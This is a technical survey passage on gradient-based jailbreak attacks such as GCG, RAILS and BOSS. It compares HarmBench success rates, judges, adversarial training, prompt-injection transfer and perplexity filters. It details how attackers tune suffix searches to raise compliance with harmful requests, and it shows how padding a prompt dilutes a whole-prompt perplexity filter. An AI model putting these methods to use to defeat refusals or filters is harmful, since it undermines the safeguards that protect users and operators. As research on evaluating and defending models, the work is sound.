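Some attacks use a judge during their search. If the same judge also scores the final results, an attack can exploit the judge's mistakes. HarmBench therefore forbids attacks from optimising against its main judge and supplies a second one, trained from a different model, for use during the search.

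HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the result contains errors. This keeps a weak model from looking safe because it is incompetent, but the scores therefore measure willingness rather than how much harm a reply could do. For copyright requests, the reply must instead contain the protected text, which a program checks against stored fingerprints of the original.

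### Scores for GCG and its rivals

The table gives success rates on the 200 standard behaviours, which are the closest to AdvBench. The first column shows how often the model complied without an attack. "GCG" finds a separate suffix for each request, and "GCG, universal" optimises one suffix over several requests. "GCG, four models" does the same over Llama 2 7B and 13B and Vicuna 7B and 13B together, so its results show transfer only for the other models.

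| | Request alone | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG | GCG, universal | GCG, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 14.5% | 28.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 36.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 75.5% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
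| Vicuna 13B | 13.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 73.3% | 48.4% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 40.9% | 45.1% | 40.5% | 56.0% | 46.3% | 82.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 90.5% | 82.7% | 78.6% |

GBDA and PEZ achieve almost nothing against models with serious refusal training. On both Vicuna models they do worse than the unmodified request. They do help on Mistral 7B, whose developers took no specific safety measures. The first column gives the baseline for judging the other results. For example, GBDA's 80% on Zephyr 7B is below the 83% of requests that Zephyr complies with when they are unmodified.

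GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is clearer on HarmBench than in the 2023 tests, where its 11-point lead on Llama 2 could have been partly luck. HarmBench tests Llama 2 again with twice as many requests, and GCG succeeds twice as often as AutoPrompt, 34.5% compared with 17.0%.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that one universal suffix beat tailored suffixes on Llama 2 7B by 84% to 56%. In HarmBench, the tailored suffixes did better, 34.5% to 20.0%. The requests and the judge were also different, but the reversal supports the suspicion that much of the 84% was due to one lucky suffix.

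Oddly, suffixes optimised on other models worked on 82.4% of requests to Orca 2 7B, while suffixes that GCG optimised on Orca itself worked on only 56.0%. Mazeika and colleagues don't explain the gap. It shows that the loss on the affirmative target is an imperfect guide to whether an attack will succeed, since minimising that loss directly on Orca worked less well than using suffixes from other models.

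Against commercial models, the four-model suffixes raised the success rate from 16.5% to 45.6% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but only from 10.0% to 14.0% on GPT-4 from the same month and from 0% to 1.2% on Claude 2. The suffixes did not help with contextual requests on GPT-4, which complied with 52.0% of them when asked plainly and 47.5% with a suffix.

Copyright requests, on which nearly every attack fails, lower HarmBench's overall averages. On Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeds on 90.0% of standard requests, 80.0% of contextual ones and 2.0% of copyright ones, an average of 65.5% over the 400 text behaviours. Papers may therefore quote either 65.5% or 90.0% for the same experiment.

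Contextual requests are the more worrying category. The researcher who found answers to half of the AdvBench sample by searching the web found none for a sample of contextual requests. With Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 58.0% of contextual requests, compared with 34.5% of standard ones. Even without an attack, the models refuse contextual requests less often than standard ones, and Vicuna 7B complied with 52.0% of them.

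### Attacks, model families and size

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that no attack works on every model and no model resists every attack. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve human-written jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 97.5% of standard requests with Orca 2 7B but only 0.5% with Llama 2 7B. GCG is the strongest attack on Llama 2 but only middling on Orca.

The second half of the conclusion holds for the open models but is doubtful for Claude 2, on which no attack had a success rate above 4.8% over all text behaviours. That figure is an imperfect measure of the model's robustness because Anthropic's service included filters that the researchers could not switch off, and attacks that need gradients could not run on it.

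HarmBench also found no relation between model size and robustness within any of six model families, for sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. GCG's success rates on the three Llama 2 models, for example, are 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0%. Robustness does differ greatly between families. The tested versions of Vicuna start from the same pretrained weights as Llama 2 and differ only in their later training, yet GCG succeeds on 90.0% of requests with Vicuna 7B and 34.5% with Llama 2 7B Chat. How developers train a model to refuse evidently matters far more than its size. Copyright requests are again an exception, because only the larger models have memorised enough text to comply.

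This casts doubt on Tan and colleagues' explanation for GCG's lower success on larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG's success rates on AdvBench were 62.6% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to size, arguing that larger models are harder to optimise against, but the HarmBench results suggest that differences in how the three developers trained their models could easily produce it. HarmBench tested no chat model smaller than 7 billion parameters, so size may still matter among smaller models.

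### R2D2: training against a moving attack

Since GCG was the most effective attack on well-defended models, Mazeika and colleagues used it to build a defence. The obvious approach, repeatedly attacking the model and training it to refuse the resulting inputs, is slow because GCG needed 20 minutes on an A100 processor to produce one input for a 7B model. New inputs are needed as the model changes, because suffixes that worked on an earlier version may not work on the current one.

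HarmBench's training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack inputs throughout training so that it doesn't have to create new ones from scratch each round. In each of 500 rounds, it picks eight inputs from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds it resets a fifth of the pool for variety. Producing eight new inputs from scratch every round would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, while all of R2D2's training took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs).

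The update combines three losses. For an attack input $x_i$ with affirmative target $t_i$, two of them are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

where $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $t$ after input $x$. The first loss pushes the model away from the compliant opening and the second pulls it towards a fixed refusal. If a suffix gives the opening "Sure thing" a probability of 0.9, the away loss is 2.30. At 0.176 it is 0.19, and at 0.01 it is 0.01, so this loss has most influence when the attack is working. The third loss is ordinary training on harmless conversations, to keep the model useful.

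Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which its developers built from the same model without trying to prevent harmful replies. Over all text behaviours, GCG's success rate was 5.9% on the R2D2 model, about 69% on Zephyr, 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on the 13B version. (The paper's tables give 5.5% or 6.3% for R2D2, depending on which behaviours they include.) R2D2 seems to have reduced general ability only modestly. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, while Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5.

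R2D2 protected much less well against attacks unlike GCG. PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary prose until the target complies, succeeded on 48.0% and 60.8% of behaviours with R2D2, not far below their 58.8% and 66.5% on Zephyr. GCG breaks Llama 2 7B Chat far more often than it breaks R2D2, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded on only 9.3% of behaviours with Llama 2 7B Chat.

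The results on contextual requests suggest that R2D2 learned to treat adversarial suffixes as a warning sign. It complied 48.0% of the time when the requests were sent with no attack, but only 21.0% with a GCG suffix, 0.8% with a GBDA suffix, and never with a four-model GCG suffix. In R2D2's training the suffixes always came with a refusal and the harmless conversations presumably had none, so the model could do well by treating strange strings as a reason to refuse. That would explain why it does so well against GCG and poorly against fluent prose. It would also mean that the 5.9% partly measures how well the model detects odd text, not just how well it recognises harmful requests.

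The suffixes used in training were also less optimized than those from a full attack. A standard attack takes 500 steps on a single suffix. The 500 training rounds total 20,000 GCG steps, or about 110 for each place in the pool, and the resets split those steps among several inputs. Even so, full-length GCG could not reach a low loss on the finished model.

### Why reported rates for GCG run from 88% to 23.7%

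HarmBench's 34.5% is one of many reported figures for GCG on Llama 2 7B. *Sockpuppetting* collects five that other papers report for AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. The 88% is from the GCG paper. The 68% seems to come from *COLD-Attack* (2024), and the 23.7% from *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024). The four lower figures come from papers that present their own attacks and use GCG as a baseline, so their researchers had less reason to tune GCG carefully.

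Randomness in GCG's search can't be the main reason for the 64-point range, at least for suffixes tailored to each request, although *Sockpuppetting* suggests that it probably is. Tan and colleagues ran each attack ten times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations they report for AdvBench are between 2 and 5 points. Chance matters more for a universal suffix, because the whole result depends on one string.

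The highest figure, 88%, also comes from an unusual test. Zou and colleagues tried a single universal suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to optimise it, and it succeeded on 22. A later paper could equally quote their 84% on new requests, or their 56% for tailored suffixes, as "GCG on Llama 2". If the lower figures come from tailored suffixes, the comparison should start from 56%, which halves the range. *Sockpuppetting* lists the other four rates second-hand and without their test conditions, so the list doesn't show that they measure the same thing as the 88% or as one another.

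The choice of judge could explain much of the remaining difference. When Tan and colleagues scored the same attacks with GPT-4o instead of by refusal phrases, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 62.6% on the Qwen model and from 68.7% to 39.9% on the Llama model. A drop of about 30 points would be enough to take a rate of 56% to the bottom of the published range. Some papers use more than one judge. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the AutoDAN paper, probably the source of the 43%, used both a phrase check and a GPT model that was given the reply but not the behaviour it was supposed to fulfil.

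Search effort varies as well. The original settings test 256,000 candidate strings per suffix. To reduce computation, Tan and colleagues tried 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in all. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis use a version of GCG that stops early if it finds no improvement for a number of steps, which they think may have slightly hurt its results. Their tailored suffixes hardly beat the plain request on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B.

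System prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, are another possible cause. They may tell the model to refuse harmful requests, and they change the text around the suffix, so a suffix optimised under one system prompt may fail under another. *COLD-Attack* examined the issue only after people reproducing the work pointed it out on GitHub, which suggests that two teams can easily run different tests without noticing.

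Equal success rates can also mislead when the tests differ. Chu and colleagues report 56% for tailored GCG suffixes on Llama 2 7B, the same as Zou and colleagues, but they used 160 questions of their own and a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Their questions are much easier to get answered. Llama 3 8B complied with 39% of them without an attack, and GCG raised this only to 51%. In HarmBench, Llama 2 7B complied with none of the standard requests without an attack, so GCG's 34.5% is due entirely to the attack.

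The causes overlap, and no study has varied them one at a time on Llama 2. The evidence supports comparing GCG with another method when one paper tests both with the same requests, judge and budget, but comparing their rates from different papers is nearly useless.

### Testing whether a reply answers the request

Refusal phrases are becoming less useful as models change. Tan and colleagues could not use them on GPT-OSS-20B, because it reasons before answering and rarely writes a stock apology. Asking a language model whether the reply complies can also be unreliable. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three recent models of 8 to 12 billion parameters a simple yes-or-no question about each reply and compared the verdicts with human labels. Gemma 4 12B counted 38% of plain refusals as compliance, and Qwen 3.5 9B counted 74% of full answers as noncompliance.

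In their alternative, a language model first reads only the reply and reconstructs the request that the reply's content would satisfy, leaving out anything it merely mentions or declines to provide. If nothing is left, the attack has failed. Otherwise, the model writes five decoys, which are requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. It then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks whichever asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The attack succeeds only if the model picks the reconstruction in at least three of the five comparisons.

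Suppose the original request is for a poem about a cat, and the reply is a poem about a dog. The reconstructed request would be "write a poem about a dog". The model should choose neither candidate each time, so the test records a failure. The phrase check would record a success, since the reply contains no refusal. In a similar real example from Davis and colleagues, a model was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent. It warned parents to keep detergent away from children, and a phrase check counted this as a jailbreak.

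Davis and colleagues compared the methods by the average gap between each method's score and the human label, on a scale from 0 to 1. On HarmBench's labelled replies, the gap was 0.22 for the reconstruction test, 0.30 for refusal phrases, 0.39 for the yes-or-no question and 0.41 for the StrongREJECT criteria. On StrongREJECT's own labelled replies, it was 0.15 for the reconstruction test and 0.56 for refusal phrases. They left out HarmBench's trained judge because it had been trained on labelled replies from the same tests, so it is unknown whether the reconstruction test is better than that judge.

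They also applied it to I-GCG and SlotGCG, two later attacks that build on GCG. The target was Qwen2-7B-Instruct and the requests came from AdvBench. The columns show which model did the judging.

| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I-GCG** | | | |
| Reconstruction test | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% |
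| **SlotGCG** | | | |
| Reconstruction test | 70% | 42% | 56% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 50% | 40% | 74% |
| Yes-or-no question | 4% | 12% | 78% |

Judged by refusal phrases, I-GCG's rate is 78% and SlotGCG's is 72%. With the yes-or-no question, I-GCG's rate ranges from 6% to 88%, depending almost entirely on the judge. The reconstruction test narrows that range to 12 points. It also puts SlotGCG ahead of I-GCG with all three models, reversing the ranking by refusal phrases. The 82-point range slightly overstates how much the judges disagree, because the judging model also guided the attack's search, so each column comes from a separate run with its own replies.

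Agreement among judges is not the same as accuracy, and the reconstruction test achieves some of its consistency by being strict. It almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real answers because their content does not reveal what the user asked. Davis and colleagues show how far this can distort a success rate. If $r$ is the share of replies from which the model reconstructs the right request, the true success rate $\varphi$ satisfies

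$$\frac{r - \beta}{1 - \beta} \;\leq\; \varphi \;\leq\; \frac{r}{1 - \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of real answers that do not reveal the request and $\beta$ is the share of failures that do. On replies that answered in full, they measured $\alpha$ at 0.42 for Qwen, 0.51 for Ministral and 0.28 for Gemma. Using the I-GCG rates in the table for $r$ gives upper limits of about 83%, 73% and 58%. These are rough, since the values of $\alpha$ come from replies to other requests and the table counts majority wins, which only approximate $r$. They still leave room for a true rate far above the 36 to 48% that the test reports, and with Qwen as the judge, even the 78% from refusal phrases is not ruled out.

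## How much the gradient helps GCG

GCG uses the gradient only to propose replacements and chooses among them by their exact losses, so a bad proposal wastes a trial but rarely does further damage. This raises the question of how well GCG would work if it proposed replacements at random.

### Random replacements

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and online banking. It used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, to get the agent to carry it out. GCG optimised tokens on both sides of the instruction, and its target was a sentence in which the agent agrees to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had taken the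 action, so the results do not depend on a judge's interpretation of the reply.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, standard GCG succeeded in about 25% of attempts, while an otherwise identical version that chose its replacement tokens at random, without the gradient, succeeded in about 33%. Each case had four separate searches, and at least one of the four succeeded in about 67% of cases with random replacements and 50% with the gradient.

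The comparison covered two of the benchmark's four task areas, with 20 cases in each. The second gap is about seven cases out of 40, which could be luck, so the safest conclusion is that random replacement did no worse. GCG was also poorly suited to the task. Across all four areas it reached 24% on this model, while TAP, which has another language model rewrite the injection, reached 45%. The gradient may have made little difference because the search as a whole was working poorly.

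Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) found much the same for jailbreaks in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), swaps random tokens in the current suffix, computes the exact loss of each new string from the model's logits and keeps the best. On Llama 2 7B, with the same suffix length and 250,000 loss evaluations each, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests and GCG on 45 ± 5%.

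The paper's headline comparison, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, mostly reflects how RAILS selects its final strings rather than how much the gradient helps. The full version of RAILS keeps a record of every string it has tried. At the end of the search, it takes 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from randomly chosen points in the search, and runs them on the model. A judge picks out the strings that drew a harmful reply, and up to 20 go forward to the final test. At the equal search budget, this selection step raised the success rate from 42% to 78% even when only one string went forward. GCG also tries thousands of strings, but the paper did not apply the same step to them.

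Random proposals can work nearly as well as gradient-guided ones if the search tries enough of them. Suppose a search tries 256 replacements per step and 1% of random replacements would lower the loss. The chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. If 10% of the tokens on a gradient shortlist would lower the loss, the chance rises only slightly, to almost 100%. But if only 0.1% of random replacements and 1% of those on the shortlist would help, the gradient raises the chance from 23% to 92%. The gradient should therefore matter most when good replacements are rare or the search tries few candidates.

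Leaving out the gradient saves very little computation, because nearly all of GCG's computation goes into calculating exact losses. The practical benefit is that an attacker needs only the model's logits, not its weights.

### Better and worse gradients

The strongest evidence that the gradient matters comes from a test with few candidates. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), ran GCG with about a twenty-fifth of its usual candidates per step and changed only how it computed the gradient. Each block of a language model adds its output to its input, so the gradient flows back both through the block's computation and through a shortcut around it. These two parts of the gradient often point in opposing directions, and the shortcut part seems to carry more of a swap's real effect on the loss.

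Giving less weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the blocks raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 38% to 62%, and a further refinement to the gradient raised it to 68%. Weakening the part that flows through the shortcut instead reduced the rate to zero. Standard GCG with the full number of trials reached 44%, so improving the gradient raised the success rate more than using 25 times as many trials did.

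The fall to zero shows that GCG depends on its gradient when it tries few candidates. A misleading gradient may be worse than none, because it can fill the shortlists with the same bad tokens step after step, while random draws keep adding new ones.

Li, Guo and colleagues also made ten universal suffixes with each method. On AdvBench requests they had not used in the search, the average success rate was 26.7% for GCG and 60.3% with the refined gradient. The success rates of the ten GCG suffixes ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%.

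GCG's 2023 lead over AutoPrompt, which computes the same gradient, also suggests that using the gradient well improves results. Both that comparison and the 2024 study show that a good gradient works better than a poor one, but neither included a search with random proposals, so they don't show whether a good gradient works better than no gradient.

A rough estimate of the gradient seems to be enough for GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exact gradient with an estimate that takes less compute, which a linear formula derives from the model's internal state. On HarmBench requests, GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B was 49.4% with exact gradients and 50.9% with estimated ones. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. The paper's random baseline is a single suffix of random tokens with no search, so its low success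 rates, 5.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama 2 7B, do not conflict with the results for random search.

### Thirty-three methods on equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) provides the broadest comparison. It mainly used AI agents to write new attack algorithms, but it also ran 33 published methods with equal compute. Each method had to make a model output ten random tokens, with the suffix as the only input. Random targets test the optimiser alone, because a suffix can't succeed by making the model generally more willing to help. For the same reason, it removed most components specific to jailbreaking.

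The table shows selected results, with the average loss over five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and, separately, the loss on Llama 2 7B. Lower is better. "Tuned" means an automatic search tried 100 combinations of the method's settings on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| | Five models | Five models, tuned | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two agent-designed methods | 1.85 | | 4.17 and 4.49 | |
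| GCG with shortcut-weighted gradient | 3.23 | 2.97 | 3.41 | 3.35 |
| GCG changing several tokens per step | 3.88 | 3.20 | 3.56 | 3.34 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | 4.15 | 3.05 |
| PGD | 4.44 | | 3.54 | |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | | 7.55 | |
| GBDA | 11.01 | | 12.15 | |
| PEZ | 11.21 | | 10.86 | |
| RAILS | 13.01 | | 11.11 | |

The figures appear to be averages per target token. If so, GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each token, so it usually fell well short of producing the string. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4. GBDA, PEZ and RAILS all ended with higher losses than that on Llama 2, so they made essentially no progress.

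RAILS had matched GCG at jailbreaking Llama 2 7B, but here it was far behind on a model of the same family and size, probably because the target was different. Chat models readily write an affirmative opening, so many replacements make one a little more likely. Few replacements do that for a string of random tokens, so a gradient should help most there. RAILS also uses a stricter loss that heavily penalises early errors in the target, which may have hurt it if the test kept that loss. But the other three gradient-free methods in the comparison also scored above 10.

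Tuning alone cut GCG's loss by 26%, to 3.26, nearly matching the best untuned result among the published methods, 3.23. Much of the progress that later papers report over GCG may therefore come from comparing a carefully tuned new method with GCG's original settings. GCG ranked fifth of twelve after the other leading methods were tuned too. On Llama 2, tuned GCG beat every other tuned method and the two best agent-designed ones. Losses vary by one or two points between targets, so small differences in the table mean little.

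Two different methods are called I-GCG. *Claudini* uses the name for the refined gradients of Li, Guo and colleagues. Most jailbreak papers use it for a method by Jia and colleagues, which changes several tokens per step, rewords the target and starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request. The table's third row tests changing several tokens per step, which gives a modest gain over untuned GCG and almost none once both are tuned.

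### Lower loss without more jailbreaks

An attack that reaches a lower loss doesn't necessarily produce more jailbreaks, because a model can output the whole affirmative target and then refuse. In one example from Nurlanov and colleagues, Llama 2 begins its reply with "Sure" and declines the request in the same sentence. The best attack by Li, Guo and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat output the exact target for 87% of requests, but the judge counted only 68% as jailbreaks, so for at least 19% of requests the attack reached its target without getting a harmful answer.

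A model can also comply without using the target's words. Suppose the request is for a poem and the target is "Sure". One suffix makes the model begin with "Of course" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. The user nearly always gets a poem, but the loss is 3.0. Another suffix makes the model begin with "Sure" 40% of the time and "Sorry" 60% of the time. The loss falls to 0.9, but a model that always writes the most probable token refuses every time.

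A low loss on one request may not carry over to others either. *Claudini* attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and tried to get harmful requests labelled safe. Three published methods reached losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on the request used for development, but succeeded on only 30 to 48% of 40 new requests. The two best agent-designed methods had higher losses on the development request, 0.13 and 0.30, but succeeded on 80% and 75% of the new ones. Ranking the five methods by average loss on the new requests gave the same order as ranking them by success rate. Loss was a good measure of success here because the target was the label itself, so an attack that produced the target had succeeded.

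### Does the target have to be fixed?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that the usual affirmative target imposes two needless constraints. It demands a particular opening, although the model might naturally begin a compliant reply in another way. It also counts every token of that opening, although the first few may decide whether the model complies. A model that writes a line break or bold heading where the target has none adds to the loss, but the answer is no less harmful. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the target's tokens and only the first $s$ matter, the loss splits into

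$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{s} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_{1:i-1}) \;-\; \sum_{i=s+1}^{k} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_{1:i-1})$$

where $x$ is the request with the adversarial tokens. They drop the second sum. To deal with the other constraint, they add an instruction to the prompt that tells the model how to begin. They also place the adversarial tokens before the request instead of after it.

The table shows success rates for universal strings optimised on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 HarmBench requests and tested on 200. The third column is the average over seven other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

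| | Llama 3 8B | Seven other models | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target (adapted GCG) | 31.5% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Only the first tokens count | 25.8% | 14.1% | 1.3% |
| Prompt states the opening | 51.0% | 44.8% | 10.7% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% | 13.5% |

Most of the improvement in transfer comes from stating the opening in the prompt. Dropping the later tokens helped only in combination with the instruction. The full method also gave steadier results, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs on Llama 3, compared with 27.6 for the usual target.

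The experiment supports the criticism only in part. It keeps the fixed target and makes it easier to reach, rather than letting the model choose its own opening. An instruction to begin in a certain way can also work as a jailbreak without any optimised tokens. Zou and colleagues found that such an instruction raised GPT-4's rate from 8.0% to 13.1%, close to the 13.5% here, although the requests and the version of GPT-4 were different. Yang and colleagues report no test of the instruction alone, so it is unclear how much the optimised tokens add on the models they transfer to.

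### Searching more widely

GCG refines a single suffix throughout, so an unlucky early choice can leave it with a poor result. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOSS (Breadth-Oriented Suffix Search), which divides the same number of steps among several searches. BOSS runs ten short searches, continues the four most promising and then picks one suffix from all the results.

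With BOSS, GCG's average success rate over three runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Each run used 20 HarmBench requests to find one universal suffix, which HarmBench's trained judge scored on the 200 standard requests. The suffix was tested on the same model used in the search, so these rates don't measure transfer to other models. Both versions made 500 updates, but BOSS took 195 minutes and GCG took 471. The paper does not explain this difference, and the two versions may not have used the same amount of computation.

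BOSS also changes how the search chooses between suffixes. GCG prefers the lowest average loss over the training requests. BOSS first discards suffixes that bring too few requests below a set loss, and then gives weight to the requests that are going worst:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(z) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}(z)|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}(z)} \ell(x, z)$$

where $\ell(x, z)$ is the loss on request $x$ with suffix $z$, and $\mathcal{H}(z)$ is the half of the requests with the highest losses. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.9 on four requests and another has 0.9 on all four. The first has the lower average, 0.8 compared with 0.9. If the model complies whenever the loss is below 1, the first suffix works on three requests and the second on all four. The average over the worse half is 1.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so this measure picks the better one.

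Two partial versions of BOSS help to separate the effects. The first searches as widely as the full version and uses the new rule to decide which searches to continue, but picks the final suffix by average loss. It reached 55.0%, compared with 78.7% when the new rule also picks the final suffix. About 24 of the 35 points therefore seem to come from choosing a better suffix at the end, not from finding better ones. The second uses the new rule only for the final choice and reached 65.2%. Xiao and colleagues don't report a version that searches widely and uses average loss throughout, or one that applies the new rule to suffixes from a single long search. The RAILS results suggest that a single search would produce plenty of suffixes to choose from.

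BOSS provides some separate evidence for breadth. For the same total of 500 updates, its suffixes transferred better on average when it started several searches instead of one. The benefit often peaked at about ten searches, probably because each search gets too few steps when there are more.

BOSS also raised Jia and colleagues' I-GCG from 29.8% to 66.8% and the method of Yang and colleagues from 64.3% to 82.7%. Without BOSS, I-GCG did worse than plain GCG, another sign that a published improvement may not hold up in someone else's test. On a second source model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, BOSS raised GCG from 70.5% to 81.0%, but these results deserve less trust because, according to their caption, all their standard deviations are placeholders.

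### Transfer to newer models

Hofer and colleagues ran the best recent test of whether GCG's results still transfer to commercial models. They optimised prompt injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven newer or larger models. They used 20 cases and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so their success rates are higher than an attacker could expect from an ordinary run.

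| | Separate injection per case | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections transferred to models almost 60 times the size of the source, but they hardly transferred at all to other developers' models. This fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion that suffixes transfer best between models with related training. Reasoning before answering protected the largest Qwen model only modestly. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, but its resistance can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because its training differs from Qwen's in many other ways.

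All the injections came from one small source model, whereas the most successful 2023 suffixes were optimised on several. Optimising on a more varied set of models might improve transfer. Nurlanov and colleagues found some evidence of this with RAILS, which can combine models with different vocabularies because it needs no gradients. Suffixes from Llama 2 alone worked on 31.7% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, while suffixes from Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together worked on 51.2%. On a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the best combination reached 22.0%. The attack could try up to 20 strings per request. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, in which case 22.0% would be nine requests.

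Xiao and colleagues report much higher transfer to a commercial model from 2025. Their GCG suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 44.8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 56.7% with BOSS. But their prompt also includes an instruction on how to begin the reply, and they did not test that prompt without the suffix. Some of the success may come from the instruction, and some from requests the model would have answered anyway.

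None of these studies tested the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. Even with full access, GCG can perform poorly on recent open models. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, it succeeded on only 5.0% of HarmBench requests with Qwen3-4B, about a tenth of the rate on the older Qwen2.5-3B. A better search may still find attacks that GCG missed. In the *Claudini* tests on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, AI agents beat every published method, largely by combining existing ideas.

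## Perplexity filters and suffixes that read as noise

GCG's success rates so far come from models that receive every prompt unfiltered. A company running a chat model can inspect each prompt first, and an adversarial suffix is often easy to spot because it looks like noise.

GCG's loss has no term for naturalness, so the search doesn't favor tokens that fit the ones before them. Very few of the possible suffixes are readable, and the search soon moves to unreadable ones. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts from GCG runs on 67 AdvBench requests. The runs began with a suffix of 20 exclamation marks, which is easy to predict, and prompts with this suffix had a perplexity below 18. Once GCG had replaced the marks, every prompt scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the whole set scored above 1,000.

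A perplexity filter scores each prompt with a language model and flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. The service can then refuse the prompt or examine it further.

### Averages and windows

The simplest filter uses the perplexity of the whole prompt. Suppose a user sends the eight words "Please write a short poem about my cat", followed by the noise "lamp river kite moon". Let each word be one token, and let the scoring model give each ordinary word a probability of 0.1 and each noise word 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

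$$10^{(8 \times 1 + 4 \times 4)/12} = 10^2 = 100$$

If the threshold is 500, the prompt passes. Adding another 36 ordinary words in front would lower the perplexity to about 18, although the noise would be just as strange.

A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and keeps the highest score. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, define it for a window of $W$ tokens and a prompt of $T$ tokens as

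$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(p) = \max_{0 \leq t \leq T-W} \exp\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} \mathrm{NLL}(p_{t+i})\right)$$

where NLL is a token's negative log-probability given everything before it. With a window of four, the last five windows of the example score as follows.

| Window | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "poem about my cat" | 10 |
| "about my cat lamp" | 56 |
| "my cat lamp river" | 316 |
| "cat lamp river kite" | 1,778 |
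| "lamp river kite moon" | 10,000 |

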